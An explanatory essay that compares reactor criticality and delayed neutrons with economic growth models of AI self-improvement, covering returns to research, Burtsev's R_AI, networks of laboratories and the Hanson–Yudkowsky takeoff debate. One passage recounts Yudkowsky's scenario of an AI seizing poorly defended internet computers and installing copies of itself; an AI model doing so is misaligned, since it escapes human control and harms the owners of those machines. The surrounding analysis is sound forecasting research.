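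Delayed neutrons also slow a reactor's response in ways that can mislead an operator. MIT calculates that if an operator suddenly raises k by a fifth of the delayed fraction, the power jumps by 25% almost at once, as the prompt chains lengthen, and then climbs slowly. A reactor at 10% of its permitted power would go to 12.5%, which hardly matters, but one at 90% would go to 112.5%. In another of MIT's examples, the operator starts pushing the control rods back in and the power keeps rising for ten more seconds, so someone watching only the power meter would conclude that the rods were not working. The power rises because fragments from earlier fissions are still building up.

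### The second threshold

If k keeps rising, the prompt neutrons alone can eventually sustain the reaction. Engineers call this point prompt critical. It occurs when k − 1 is about equal to β, which is at roughly k = 1.0065 for uranium-235.

An MIT example shows the change with 10,000 neutrons. When the reactor is exactly critical, 9,935 of the next generation are prompt and 65 are delayed. Raising k by half of β gives 10,033 neutrons, but only 9,968 of them are prompt. That is fewer than the original 10,000, so the reaction can't grow until the delayed neutrons arrive. Raising k by one and a half times β gives 10,098 neutrons, of which 10,032 are prompt. Each generation of prompt neutrons is then larger than the last, and the next one arrives within a fraction of a millisecond.

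The table gives doubling times for a uranium-235 reactor, calculated with one average group of delayed neutrons. The calculation includes the prompt generation time, which the one-group formula leaves out.

| k | Doubling time with a prompt generation of 0.001 s (graphite) | Doubling time with a prompt generation of 0.0001 s (ordinary water) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0006 | 87 s | 85 s |
| 1.003 | 11 s | 10 s |
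| 1.006 | 1.5 s | 0.9 s |
| 1.0065 | 1.0 s | 0.34 s |
| 1.007 | 0.7 s | 0.13 s |
| 1.01 | 0.2 s | 0.02 s |

Well below the second threshold, making a reactor's prompt generations ten times shorter barely changes how fast its power grows, because growth is limited by how quickly radioactive fragments decay, which stays the same. Well above the threshold, the same change makes the power grow ten times as fast.

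Growth speeds up steeply but continuously as k rises, and the change is steeper when prompt generations are shorter. In ordinary water, raising k from 1.003 to 1.01 makes the neutrons double about 500 times as fast, although the amount by which k exceeds one only a little more than triples. Averaging the generation times of fast and slow paths works only as long as growth depends on the slow path. At k = 1.01, the average of 0.08 seconds implies a doubling time of more than five seconds, but the actual doubling time is a fifth of a second in graphite and a fiftieth of a second in water.

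Physicists at Los Alamos deliberately crossed the second threshold in 1945. *Controlled Production of an Explosive Nuclear Chain Reaction* (Baker, Bistline and colleagues, 1945) describes a machine nicknamed the dragon, which dropped a slug of enriched uranium through a hole in a larger uranium assembly. For about a hundredth of a second, as the slug passed the centre, the slug and assembly together were supercritical on prompt neutrons alone. In that time the neutron population grew by a factor of up to 10¹², or about forty doublings. The same growth would have taken most of an hour in Fermi's pile. One burst heated the uranium by more than 6°C within a few milliseconds. The operators stood behind five feet of concrete and earth because a slug that stuck halfway would have caused an explosion equal to a few ounces of high explosive.

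The dragon was safe because gravity carried the slug out before the neutrons had multiplied too far. Operators of some research reactors also deliberately pulse them beyond prompt critical, using fuel that weakens the reaction as it heats up. Power stations have to stay well below the threshold. Yudkowsky borrowed the term "prompt critical" for an AI that could reinvest its gains quickly, without waiting for new chip factories.

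Engineers use dollars to measure how far a reactor is above critical, with one dollar equal to the whole delayed fraction. Chicago Pile-1 ran at about nine cents. The size of a dollar depends on the fuel. *Prompt and Delayed Neutrons*, a training page for reactor staff, lists a delayed fraction of 0.0065 for uranium-235 and 0.0021 for plutonium-239. At k = 1.003, a water-moderated uranium-235 reactor doubles its power every ten seconds, slowly enough for an operator to respond. A plutonium-239 reactor with the same k and prompt generation time would already be past prompt critical and would double its power in less than a tenth of a second.

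## How a multiplication factor differs from returns to research effort

Neutrons in a reactor die away when the multiplication factor is below one and multiply when it is above one. Models of AI research also have a threshold at one for returns to research effort, but progress is already under way below that threshold and starts to speed up above it.

Suppose a pile has a constant factor slightly above one. The number of neutrons, N, then grows by the same percentage every minute, which in symbols is dN/dt = γN. The left side is the rate at which N changes, and γ is the growth rate. Growth models of AI put a measure of AI ability, A, in place of N and raise it to a power:

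dA/dt = cA^p,

where c is a positive constant. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), works through the possibilities. A rises in a straight line if p = 0, with the square of time if p = 1/2, and exponentially if p = 1. If p is above one, A eventually outgrows every exponential.

A steady supercritical chain reaction therefore has p = 1, the borderline case in the growth model. Twice as many neutrons cause twice as many fissions, because each neutron's chance of causing another fission does not depend on how many other neutrons there are. Raising k makes the number of neutrons double sooner but leaves p at 1. For p to exceed 1, each unit has to become more productive as the total rises.

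Dividing both sides of the growth equation by A gives the growth rate, γ = cA^(p−1), which is positive for every value of p. As A grows, this rate falls if p is below one and rises if p is above one. So k determines whether there is any growth, while p determines whether growth accelerates. An AI programme with p below one resembles a supercritical pile whose k keeps falling towards one but never reaches it. Calling such a programme "subcritical" risks suggesting that its progress will die out, as the neutrons in a subcritical pile do.

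A branching process counts things like neutrons or infected patients, which drop out after one generation, so the population shrinks unless new ones replace them. The growth equation has no term that reduces A, because a training method remains available once researchers have found it.

### A field staffed by AIs

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2025) illustrates the threshold with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. The hardware is fixed, but research makes the software more efficient, and each doubling of efficiency lets the same hardware run twice as many AIs. The first doubling takes two papers, so after two months there are two AIs.

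Suppose each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, so the second needs six and the third needs eighteen. Two AIs write six papers in three months, and four AIs write eighteen in four and a half. Each doubling therefore takes 50% longer than the last, which Eth and Davidson call a "fizzle". The doublings still continue indefinitely, though the tenth takes more than six years.

If the second doubling instead needs only three papers and the third needs four and a half, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and the infinite series takes eight months in total. Ideas get harder to find in both versions. The outcome depends on whether the number of papers needed per doubling grows faster or slower than the number of AIs, which doubles each time.

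If the papers needed also double every time, each doubling takes two months and growth is exponential. Economists call this a knife-edge case because it requires an exact tie, whereas in a chain reaction any constant factor above one produces exponential growth. Eth and Davidson suggest that people might still keep AI on the knife edge by restraining research when progress feels too fast and loosening the restraints when it feels too slow. They compare this with the COVID pandemic, when lockdowns came and went as cases rose and fell, and the reproduction number stayed near one in many countries for long periods.

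### The standard growth model

Most of this literature starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β).

Jones used A for the level of technology in an economy. AI researchers usually use it for software efficiency, meaning how much useful work an AI system does per unit of computing. L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant for how productive that labour is. The two exponents are easier to read after dividing by A, so that the left side is the growth rate:

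(1/A) dA/dt = δL^λA^(−β).

The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. In practice, researchers repeat each other's work and spend time coordinating, so λ is probably lower. At λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress about 1.5 times as fast.

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. (Physicists use the same letter for the delayed-neutron fraction, which is unrelated.) At β = 1, doubling A halves the growth rate a given team can achieve, so the team adds the same amount to A every year. At β = 0.5, doubling A cuts the growth rate by about 29%. At β = 0, ideas never get harder to find.

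With a fixed number of human researchers, p is 1 − β, which is below one whenever ideas get harder, so progress slows. Technology can still grow exponentially if the number of researchers keeps rising. Because that rise comes from outside the research process, economists call the model semi-endogenous. For the growth rate to stay constant, L^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β, so A grows λ/β times as fast as L. The returns ratio, r = λ/β, is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort.

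Researchers can therefore estimate r while humans still do most of the research. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains the conventional reasoning that if algorithms have improved faster than the research inputs behind them have grown, the returns look strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty. The available estimates of r fall on both sides of one.

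To close the loop, suppose that AI does all the research and that the computing power available for it, C, stays fixed. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λA^(1+λ−β),

and the growth exponent is p = 1 + λ − β. A better A now has two opposite effects, a larger workforce and harder remaining problems. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, which is the same condition as r > 1.

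Modellers disagree about whether this simple version understates or overstates the case for acceleration. The A in it is efficiency, so the model describes a growing number of equally clever AIs. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making its successors cleverer. Epoch AI, in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, points to an error in the other direction. The model assumes that thinking alone drives progress, but researchers also run experiments. If better software doesn't greatly reduce the compute those experiments need, fixed hardware will slow the loop and the model will overstate the case for acceleration.

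### Two worked cases

Each time A doubles, its growth rate cA^(p−1) changes by a factor of 2^(p−1), so each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before.

If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, then r = 1.2 and p = 1.1, and each doubling of A takes about 93% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes six months, the next three take about 5.6, 5.2 and 4.9 months. After ten doublings, A has grown about a thousandfold, and the eleventh takes three months. In the equation, A reaches infinity after seven and a half years. No real process can do this, and Ord shows that the result depends on research cycles becoming endlessly shorter.

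With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, both r and p are 0.5. The square root of A then rises by the same amount every month, so A grows with the square of time. If the first doubling again takes six months, the next three take about 8.5, 12 and 17 months.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ equal to β | λ = 0.5, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth exponent p | 1.1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Growth in the first year | 4.2-fold | 4-fold | 3.3-fold |
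| Growth in the fifth year | 30-fold | 4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Total growth over five years | 65,000-fold | 1,000-fold | 26-fold |

The three programmes look much alike in the first year and separate only later. The annual growth rate of the one on the right falls from 234% in the first year to 21% in the tenth, but its progress keeps getting faster in absolute terms. If A starts at 1, the first year adds 2.3 and the tenth adds nearly 15.

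A subcritical chain has a finite expected total, whereas in any growth model of this form with p below one, A eventually passes every level. Ord notes that this unlimited growth is a by-product of the power law, in which the difficulty of research rises smoothly forever. The equation cannot represent a field that runs out of ideas, so it can't be evidence that AI research won't run out of them.

### What r reproduces

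According to Epoch AI, progress accelerates if a given percentage improvement in software leads to a larger percentage improvement from the AI research that follows, and slows if it leads to a smaller one. On this reading, r is a reproduction number for percentage improvements in software.

If one of two identical AI programmes gets a software trick that raises its A by 1%, its AI workforce also grows by 1%, which raises its growth rate by λ%. Its remaining problems are also harder, which lowers its growth rate by β%. If both programmes are growing at a rate v, the lead produces further lead at a rate of λv and decays at a rate of βv.

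Epidemiologists divide a patient's infection rate by their recovery rate to find how many people the patient infects on average. A patient who infects 0.3 people a day and recovers at a rate of 0.1 per day, or after ten days on average, infects 0.3/0.1 = 3 people. Similarly, a lead that generates new lead at rate λv and wears away at rate βv produces λv/βv = λ/β = r times its own size in new lead before it is gone.

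With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the 1% lead shrinks to 0.5% by the time A has quadrupled. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the lead grows slowly, reaching 2% only after A has increased about a thousandfold. A discovery helps everyone who comes later in both programmes, but its percentage effect shrinks over time in the first and grows in the second.

A lasting improvement in outside conditions behaves like the steady supply of newcomers in a subcritical family. Suppose r is 0.5 and someone permanently increases the programme's computing power by 1%. The extra AI labour eventually raises A by 0.5%. That adds another 0.5% of labour, which raises A by a further 0.25%, and later rounds add 0.125% and so on. The total increase in A is 1%, and half of it comes from the feedback loop, even though the loop is well below its threshold.

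### Burtsev's R_AI

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a reproduction number for AI research without assuming the standard model. He describes capability by a quantity x on a logarithmic scale, so that equal steps in x are equal percentage improvements. Its speed is

dx/dt = b × f(x) × e^Φ.

Here b is baseline research productivity, which reflects things like staff and spending. The function f(x) falls as research gets harder. The last factor is the boost AI gives to research, and Φ depends on capability a time τ earlier, because an improvement has to reach a working model before it can help find the next one.

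Three further quantities describe how the loop responds to a small step in x. The hardening rate σ is the proportional fall in f(x) per unit of x. The recursive gain a is the proportional rise in research productivity that each unit of x would bring if nothing went to waste. The fraction χ is the part of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment and ends up in a successor model. For a small lead ξ in a programme moving at speed v, Burtsev finds

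dξ/dt = −vσ × ξ(t) + vχa × ξ(t − τ).

The first term is the lead wearing away, and the second is the new lead that it generates after the delay. Dividing one rate by the other gives

R_AI = χa/σ.

Small leads grow if R_AI is above one and fade if it is below. The delay τ does not affect this threshold. A constant lead is the same size now as it was τ ago, so the two terms cancel exactly when χa = σ. Delayed neutrons similarly slow a reactor's response greatly without changing the point at which k equals one.

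The standard model is a special case. Let x be the natural logarithm of A. Dividing the equation for fully automated research by A then gives

dx/dt = δC^λ × e^(−βx) × e^(λx).

The first factor is Burtsev's b. The second is f(x), which falls at the rate β, so σ = β. The third is the boost from AI, with Φ = λx and no delay, so χa = λ. Therefore, R_AI = λ/β = r.

Burtsev's version is more useful than r for a real laboratory because it includes losses. With a gain of 0.6 and a hardening rate of 0.5, R_AI is 1.2 if the whole gain reaches the next model. If a fifth of the gain is lost to failed tests and review queues, χ is 0.8 and R_AI is 0.96, just under the threshold. Burtsev distinguishes χ from autonomy, because χ can be high when people review AI-generated research efficiently and low when a system works entirely alone but produces results that nobody can use.

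The multiplication factor also describes only the loop's current state. The gain and the hardening rate can both change as capability rises, and in Burtsev's scenarios a programme that crosses the threshold eventually falls back below it.

### Multiplying and adding elasticities

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), Cunningham, Althoff and seven other economists reach a closely related condition by a different method. They draw AI research as a diagram in which each arrow leads from an input to something that depends on it. Each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage change in the output caused by a 1% change in the input. They multiply the elasticities along each loop, add the products, and compare the total with one.

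The simple model has two loops from A back to the rate of new discoveries. In the direct loop, because ideas get harder to find, a 1% rise in A changes the absolute rate of discovery by 1 − β per cent. In the loop through the AI workforce, a 1% rise in A brings 1% more AI labour, which brings λ per cent more discovery. The total is 1 − β + λ, the growth exponent p. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, p is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, and with λ = 0.5 and β = 1, it is 0 + 0.5 = 0.5.

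Cunningham and colleagues say that the acceleration of AI progress is self-sustaining when this total exceeds one while human labour and computing power stay fixed. They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people apply it to any feedback and others only to growth that is faster than exponential or involves no humans, as two of them explain in a note for METR, which assesses the risks of advanced AI.

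The rule is most useful when a loop has several links. Better software may raise capability, capability may raise total research effort, and research effort may produce discoveries. Suppose that 1% better software adds 2% to capability on some scale, and each 1% of capability adds only 0.3% to research effort, because people and experiments still supply most of it. Multiplying these two links gives 0.6, and multiplying that by λ, which is also 0.6, gives the whole loop a strength of 0.36. Adding the direct loop of 0.5 brings the total to 0.86. Because this is below 1, progress slows down, even though the returns ratio is still 1.2.

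Rearranging the same sum shows why. Subtract the direct loop from both sides of the condition and divide by β, and it becomes

r × (effect of software on capability) × (effect of capability on research effort) > 1.

In the example this is 1.2 × 2 × 0.3 = 0.72. A returns ratio above one is therefore enough only when research effort rises at least in proportion to software efficiency, as it does when AI does all the work. A high historical value of r does not prove that acceleration has begun, because r does not measure how much research effort rises with software efficiency.

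Simple addition works as long as only A accumulates. But AI companies also spend their revenue on chips, which help produce better AI and more revenue. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) analyse economies with many such links, including research fields that make each other more productive. They find that growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

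Calculating that combined strength requires a table of elasticities, one for each pair of quantities. The simple total is replaced by the table's dominant eigenvalue, which is the factor by which the whole set multiplies once its members have settled into stable proportions. Burtsev uses the same mathematics for laboratories that learn from each other. Suppose a 1% lead at either of two laboratories generates a lead of 0.8% at the same laboratory and 0.3% at the other. Each laboratory is subcritical on its own, at 0.8, but the pair is supercritical, at 1.1. A company could therefore correctly measure its own loop as below one while its industry as a whole is above one.

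### Numbers that cross one together

Papers on this subject often use the same letter for different quantities. Ord writes r for the exponent p, while Epoch AI, like Eth and Davidson, uses r for the returns ratio. With fully automated research, the two quantities cross one at the same moment, so confusing them doesn't matter if the only question is whether a programme is above or below one. Away from one, their values can differ widely.

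| λ | β | r, which equals R_AI | p, which equals the total elasticity | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 1.2 | 1.17 | 0.89 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 1.1 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 1.7 | 1.42 | 0.75 |

The second and last rows show the two versions of Eth and Davidson's field of AIs, in which ten researchers always achieve ten times as much as one.

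The two quantities are related by p − 1 = β(r − 1), so they are equal only when β is one or both quantities are one. An r of 1.2 can produce different rates of acceleration, as the fourth and fifth rows show, and an r of 2 can produce exactly the same growth as an r of 1.2 if λ and β are both small. An r of 2 means that progress will accelerate, but calculating how sharply also requires β. For a given r, more duplicated effort brings the growth curve closer to an exponential, whether growth was accelerating or slowing. Eth and Davidson leave this effect out of their graphs and acknowledge that including it would bring all the curves closer together.

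### Fast below the threshold, slow above it

The speed v appears in both terms of Burtsev's equation for a small lead, so it cancels when one term is divided by the other. Doubling research spending can double v, but leads then both reproduce and wear away twice as fast, so R_AI does not change. Burtsev concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient for exceeding the threshold.

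Early speed can be a misleading guide to which programme will run away. Suppose one programme has λ = 0.5 and β = 1, so r is 0.5, but it is so well funded that its first doubling takes three months. Another has λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, so r is 1.2, but its first doubling takes four years. After ten years, the first programme's software is about 300 times as efficient as at the start, and the second's is only about six times as efficient. Anyone comparing their results at any point in that decade would pick the wrong programme as the runaway, because the second takes 33 years to catch up.

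In a less extreme case from Eth and Davidson, software efficiency is doubling every month when AI takes over all the research, and r is 0.7. Each doubling then takes about 35% longer than the last, but efficiency still rises about thirtyfold in a little under a year. They put this in the same broad range as the annual improvement in leading AI systems at the time of writing, including growth in hardware. A government worried about how quickly AI will change therefore has reason to care about such a year, even though the loop is below its threshold.

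Extra money and chips can still affect R_AI indirectly. Burtsev's result that spending does not change the threshold holds only if the other quantities stay the same, and he notes that more computing power could increase the gain from AI or help more of its discoveries survive testing. A laboratory might have a low χ only because it lacks chips for experiments. Buying more would then both speed up research and push the loop towards self-amplification, and a graph of the laboratory's progress would not separate the two effects. Burtsev argues that to separate them, researchers need to estimate the recursive gain and how much harder research becomes over successive development cycles.

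## Whether AI progress has individuals that reproduce

A branching process fits Galton's surname problem almost perfectly. Men are easy to count, and the number of sons one man has has little effect on the number a stranger has. Watson could assume that every man had the same chances of having no sons, one son, two sons and so on, without much error. Children inherit their surname from only one parent, so every man belongs to exactly one line.

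The theory applies to AI research only if research meets the same four conditions: it has countable individuals, they reproduce independently, they all have the same offspring probabilities, and each offspring has a single identifiable parent. The individual could be a model, a running copy of a model, a research idea or a laboratory.

### Models and their copies

If the individual is a model, its offspring are the successors it helps to build. They are easy to count, but the count is almost useless for measuring progress. A company that replaces each model with one successor has a multiplication factor of exactly one, whether the successor is better or worse. If it replaces one model with a large, a medium and a small version, the factor for that generation is three, even if none of them is an improvement.

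Good's argument was about the quality of successive machines. A factor for quality can be defined as the ratio of one gain to the previous one, as with the gains of 10, 5 and 2.5 points earlier, but this ratio is not a number of offspring that varies by chance. The other conditions for a branching process also fail. Each model differs from its parent in how well it can build a successor, and it faces harder problems than its parent did. Each successor also has many parents, because engineers, older models and rivals' published methods all contribute to it.

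Running copies of an AI are also easy to count, but they don't produce one another. An operator starts as many as the chips allow, and if half of them crash, the operator restarts them. In Eth and Davidson's hypothetical field of AI researchers, the number of copies doubles whenever research makes the software twice as efficient. All the existing copies did that research together, so no particular copy is the parent of any new one.

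Copies of one model are also far from independent. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that today's AI agents are many instances of the same training, and argues that recursive amplification needs more varied input. Suppose each of a hundred copies has a 10% chance of solving a problem. If their results are independent, at least one copy will almost certainly solve it, but if a shared blind spot makes them all succeed or fail together, the chance is still 10%.

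The spread of a self-copying program would be a true branching process. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined a slowly improving AI that takes over poorly defended computers on the internet. If each copy broke into other machines and installed itself there, it would have literal offspring, as a computer virus does, until the vulnerable machines ran out. This copying would not itself improve the program.

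### Ideas with several parents

Yudkowsky was more interested in what the AI could do with the captured hardware. Each improvement to its code would run on 10,000 times as much hardware, and would be more likely to lead to another improvement. He compared this with adding uranium to a pile, which gives each neutron more atoms to hit. AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* describes the analogy in similar terms, and distinguishes it from the jump in explosive power that came with atomic bombs. In this version the neutron corresponds to an improvement, which is close to Turing's original analogy, where it corresponded to an idea.

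An idea's offspring are the further ideas it prompts. Ideas have no natural unit, but the choice of unit doesn't affect the multiplication factor as long as it stays the same from one generation to the next. Counting every idea as two half-ideas, for instance, would double both generations and leave the factor unchanged. But if researchers start splitting the same work into more papers, counting papers will make ideas appear to multiply faster than they do.

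Parentage is a bigger problem, because an idea can have several parents, whereas a surname comes from only one. Suppose a hundred ideas combine in pairs to produce a hundred new ones, with each old idea contributing to two new ones. Removing one old idea would eliminate two new ones, so by that measure each old idea has two offspring. But the number of ideas hasn't grown, so the growth factor is one. Splitting the credit for each new idea between its parents gives the right growth factor, but it no longer measures how many new ideas depend on each old one.

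When ideas combine to produce new ones, the factor can also depend on how many ideas there are. Suppose each pair of ideas has a 1% chance of producing a new one, and old ideas drop out after one generation. Ten ideas form 45 pairs and produce 0.45 new ideas on average, a hundred form 4,950 pairs and produce about 50, and three hundred form 44,850 pairs and produce about 450. A field with fewer than about 200 ideas fades away, while a larger one grows faster than exponentially.

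Such a field has a critical size, as Fermi's pile did, but no fixed multiplication factor. Real ideas probably combine much less freely, since most pairs are unrelated and researchers have time to try only a few. Still, any model with a constant factor leaves out this effect.

### Multi-type processes

Laboratories rarely produce other laboratories, except when staff leave to found a rival. Improvements do pass between them. The same improvement may also lead to more progress at one laboratory than at another, so a single set of offspring probabilities won't describe every laboratory.

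The version of the theory for this situation is called a multi-type branching process. Each type of individual has its own offspring probabilities, and its offspring can be of any type. Instead of the single factor m, the process has a table of average offspring numbers, with a column for each type of parent and a row for each type of offspring. Epidemiologists use the same kind of table, called the next-generation matrix, when, for example, children and adults infect each other at different rates.

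If every type can eventually lead to every other, the matrix's largest eigenvalue replaces m as both the long-run growth factor per generation and the number that determines whether a line can survive.

Suppose each unit of improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.7 units of further improvement at the same laboratory and 0.4 at the other. The matrix is

| | From laboratory A | From laboratory B |
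|---|---|---|
| To laboratory A | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| To laboratory B | 0.4 | 0.7 |

On its own, each laboratory is subcritical. The next table follows 100 units of improvement that begin at A.

| Generation | Laboratory A | Laboratory B | Total | A with no exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 70 | 40 | 110 | 70 |
| 2 | 65 | 56 | 121 | 49 |
| 3 | 67.9 | 65.2 | 133.1 | 34.3 |
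| 4 | 73.6 | 72.8 | 146.4 | 24.0 |

The total grows by 10% each generation, because every unit leads to 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 units across the two laboratories, so the largest eigenvalue is 1.1. The matrix's other eigenvalue is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, so the gap between the laboratories shrinks to 30% of its size each generation. A's improvements fall for two generations and start to rise in the third, so someone who watched A for only the first two would conclude that its progress was dying away.

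Two subcritical laboratories become supercritical together when the product of the transfers between them exceeds the product of the amounts by which their internal factors fall short of one. Here the transfers give 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the internal factors of 0.7 give 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Both transfers must be above zero, so if A publishes everything and B publishes nothing, the pair stays subcritical however much B learns from A. With more laboratories, each transfer can be smaller. Four laboratories with internal factors of 0.7 reach the threshold when each passes 0.1 to each of the other three.

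Burtsev states the general result for any number of laboratories, firms or countries when improvements spread without delay. The result uses a matrix in which each entry is the gain that one actor's improvement brings to another, divided by the rate at which research gets harder for the receiver. Small leads die away if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is below one and grow if it is above one.

Burtsev also simulates three invented networks of three actors each, starting in 2026, and records when an actor first passes each of two milestones. Burtsev places the first, artificial general intelligence (AGI), halfway to the limit of the current research paradigm, and the second, artificial superintelligence (ASI), four fifths of the way.

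| Network | Research effort | Delay | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories, little exchange | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open ecosystem, strong exchange | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Global competition, uneven exchange | 1.2 | 1.0 year | 9.0 | 4.5 |

The open network gets from AGI to ASI in less than half the time the closed one takes, even though it has less research effort, a longer delay and no member that is supercritical alone. Its stronger exchange must be the reason, because less effort and a longer delay would both slow it down. But Burtsev chose the strength of the exchange and describes all the parameters as illustrative. The simulation therefore shows that sharing can matter more than effort, though it doesn't show whether it does among real laboratories.

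### Networks of fields

The same mathematics applies when the members of the network are whole fields of research. In the simplest model in *Technology networks* (2017), activity in one field of technology speeds up activity in the fields linked to it. If the links form a closed loop, activity in the loop grows exponentially, and the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links determines the rate. If there is no loop, that eigenvalue is zero, and steady activity in one field makes activity in the next grow linearly and in the one after that grow with the square of time. Yudkowsky's distinction between cascades and cycles corresponds exactly to this model's distinction between networks without loops and networks with them.

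The threshold in that model is zero instead of one because activity never fades, so any loop, however weak, produces exponential growth. If activity in every field faded at some steady rate, growth would require the loop's strength divided by that rate to exceed one. *Technology networks* notes that exponential growth agrees with the record of patents and productivity. That is weak support for the model, because a rising number of researchers would produce the same curve without a self-sustaining loop.

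Davidson and colleagues assume that ideas get harder to find, so their technological and economic feedback loops have to be strong enough to overcome this. In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and just 5% of work elsewhere leads to a singularity, meaning infinite output in the equations, within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if task automation advances fast enough. Software research does not have to reach the threshold on its own, because other fields can contribute.

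### Hanson's objections

In the 2008 debate, Hanson doubted that one team could keep a strong improvement loop to itself. His test case was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better tools, including better tools for building tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team had demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it then lost most of its funding and dispersed. Hanson thought the tools had not made the team radically productive, "even at the task of improving their tools". He argued that a good tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

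Hanson later compared minds to cities. Cities work well by getting many details right, so nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to let one planner build a city that outcompetes all the others. He expected minds to improve in the same gradual way.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak to count as a test. A better tool or scientific method leaves the human brain as it was, while an AI could rewrite the program that does its thinking. He also expected an AI's improvements to stay with the AI that made them. AI programs in 2008 had such different designs that one could hardly use what another had learned. Improvements to the code would be just as hard to trade, and human brains could not install them at all.

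In terms of the matrix, Hanson expected large transfers between laboratories, and Yudkowsky expected large internal factors with transfers near zero. Events have favoured Hanson on transfers. Most leading language models use the same basic design, the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, and laboratories routinely adopt each other's methods. Laboratories also try to limit this spread, which would make no sense if methods could not spread. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence from METR's assessment of its research in November 2026, on the grounds that it might help other companies.

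However, the loop can be strong even when transfers are large. In the economy-wide speed-up that Yudkowsky attributed to Hanson, the largest eigenvalue could be well above one even if no single firm came close. Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about speed, but much of their dispute was over whether one project would capture the gains.

### Tested abstractions

Hanson also objected to the method of argument. He wrote that people always understand new things through abstractions, which keep some details and ignore others. Because it is easy to invent an abstraction that fits a distant event, he thought an abstraction should first prove useful on nearby cases where we can check it. He preferred concepts from the economics of growth, which thousands of researchers had tried out over decades.

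Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have foreseen the effects of human intelligence using only abstractions tested before humans existed. Hanson conceded that some imaginary observers would not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. Yudkowsky also argued that one can predict a new event from familiar parts. For example, someone who knows the chemistry of hemlock and the human body can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates without having seen it kill anyone.

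That is a good reply when somebody has measured the parts, as Fermi's team had. Yudkowsky said in the debate that he would use k "metaphorically", and in *Hard Takeoff* he doubted that mathematics could predict the course of a takeoff quantitatively. He still predicted that a self-improving AI would either stall or explode, since anything in between would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns. A commenter objected that Yudkowsky's equation for compound growth allows any growth rate, with no line between slow and fast. Yudkowsky answered a similar objection by saying that the speeds humans would find gradual are a tiny part of the possible range. That is a guess about which rates are likely, and it doesn't follow from the neutron analogy.

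The growth models come closer to meeting Hanson's standard. According to Cunningham and colleagues, studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors put the elasticity of new discoveries with respect to existing technology well below one, so progress has needed ever more research effort. These studies test the part of the model in which ideas get harder to find, but they cannot test the loop from AI back to research, because those industries did not have one.

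### Where the "self" begins and ends

Salvaggio argues that what counts as the "self" in recursive self-improvement depends on where one draws the boundary around the system. One commenter on *Hard Takeoff* had dismissed the issue, saying that an AI that can write a better AI can do so whether or not it calls the result "itself".

The commenter is right that the label makes no difference to what happens, but the boundary does affect the measured factor. In the example above, the factor is 0.7 with the boundary around one laboratory and 1.1 with it around both. Burtsev draws the boundary around the whole research system, including its people.

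Salvaggio cites a test in which AI agents, working alone, received the research questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work. The agents handled the engineering but kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed. This is evidence that a loop containing only those agents is weak. It is much weaker evidence about a laboratory whose researchers notice a dead end and redirect the agents, because the researchers' judgement is part of that loop.

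### Feedback gain and extinction

A process can have a threshold at one without having individuals that reproduce. For example, when a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker, it picks up the sound from the speaker, and the amplifier sends that sound out again. Engineers call the fraction that comes back on each pass the feedback gain. If each pass returns 90% of the original strength, the sound builds up to ten times its initial level and stays there. If each pass returns more than 100%, the sound grows into a howl until the amplifier reaches its limit.

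The formula for the total, 1/(1 − m), is the same as for a subcritical family. It uses only averages, so it also works for sound or percentage leads. The largest eigenvalue carries over for the same reason. Both require small changes to have proportionate effects and gains to stay roughly constant over the period. The first requirement fails when ideas combine freely, and the second gradually fails as research gets harder or easier to automate.

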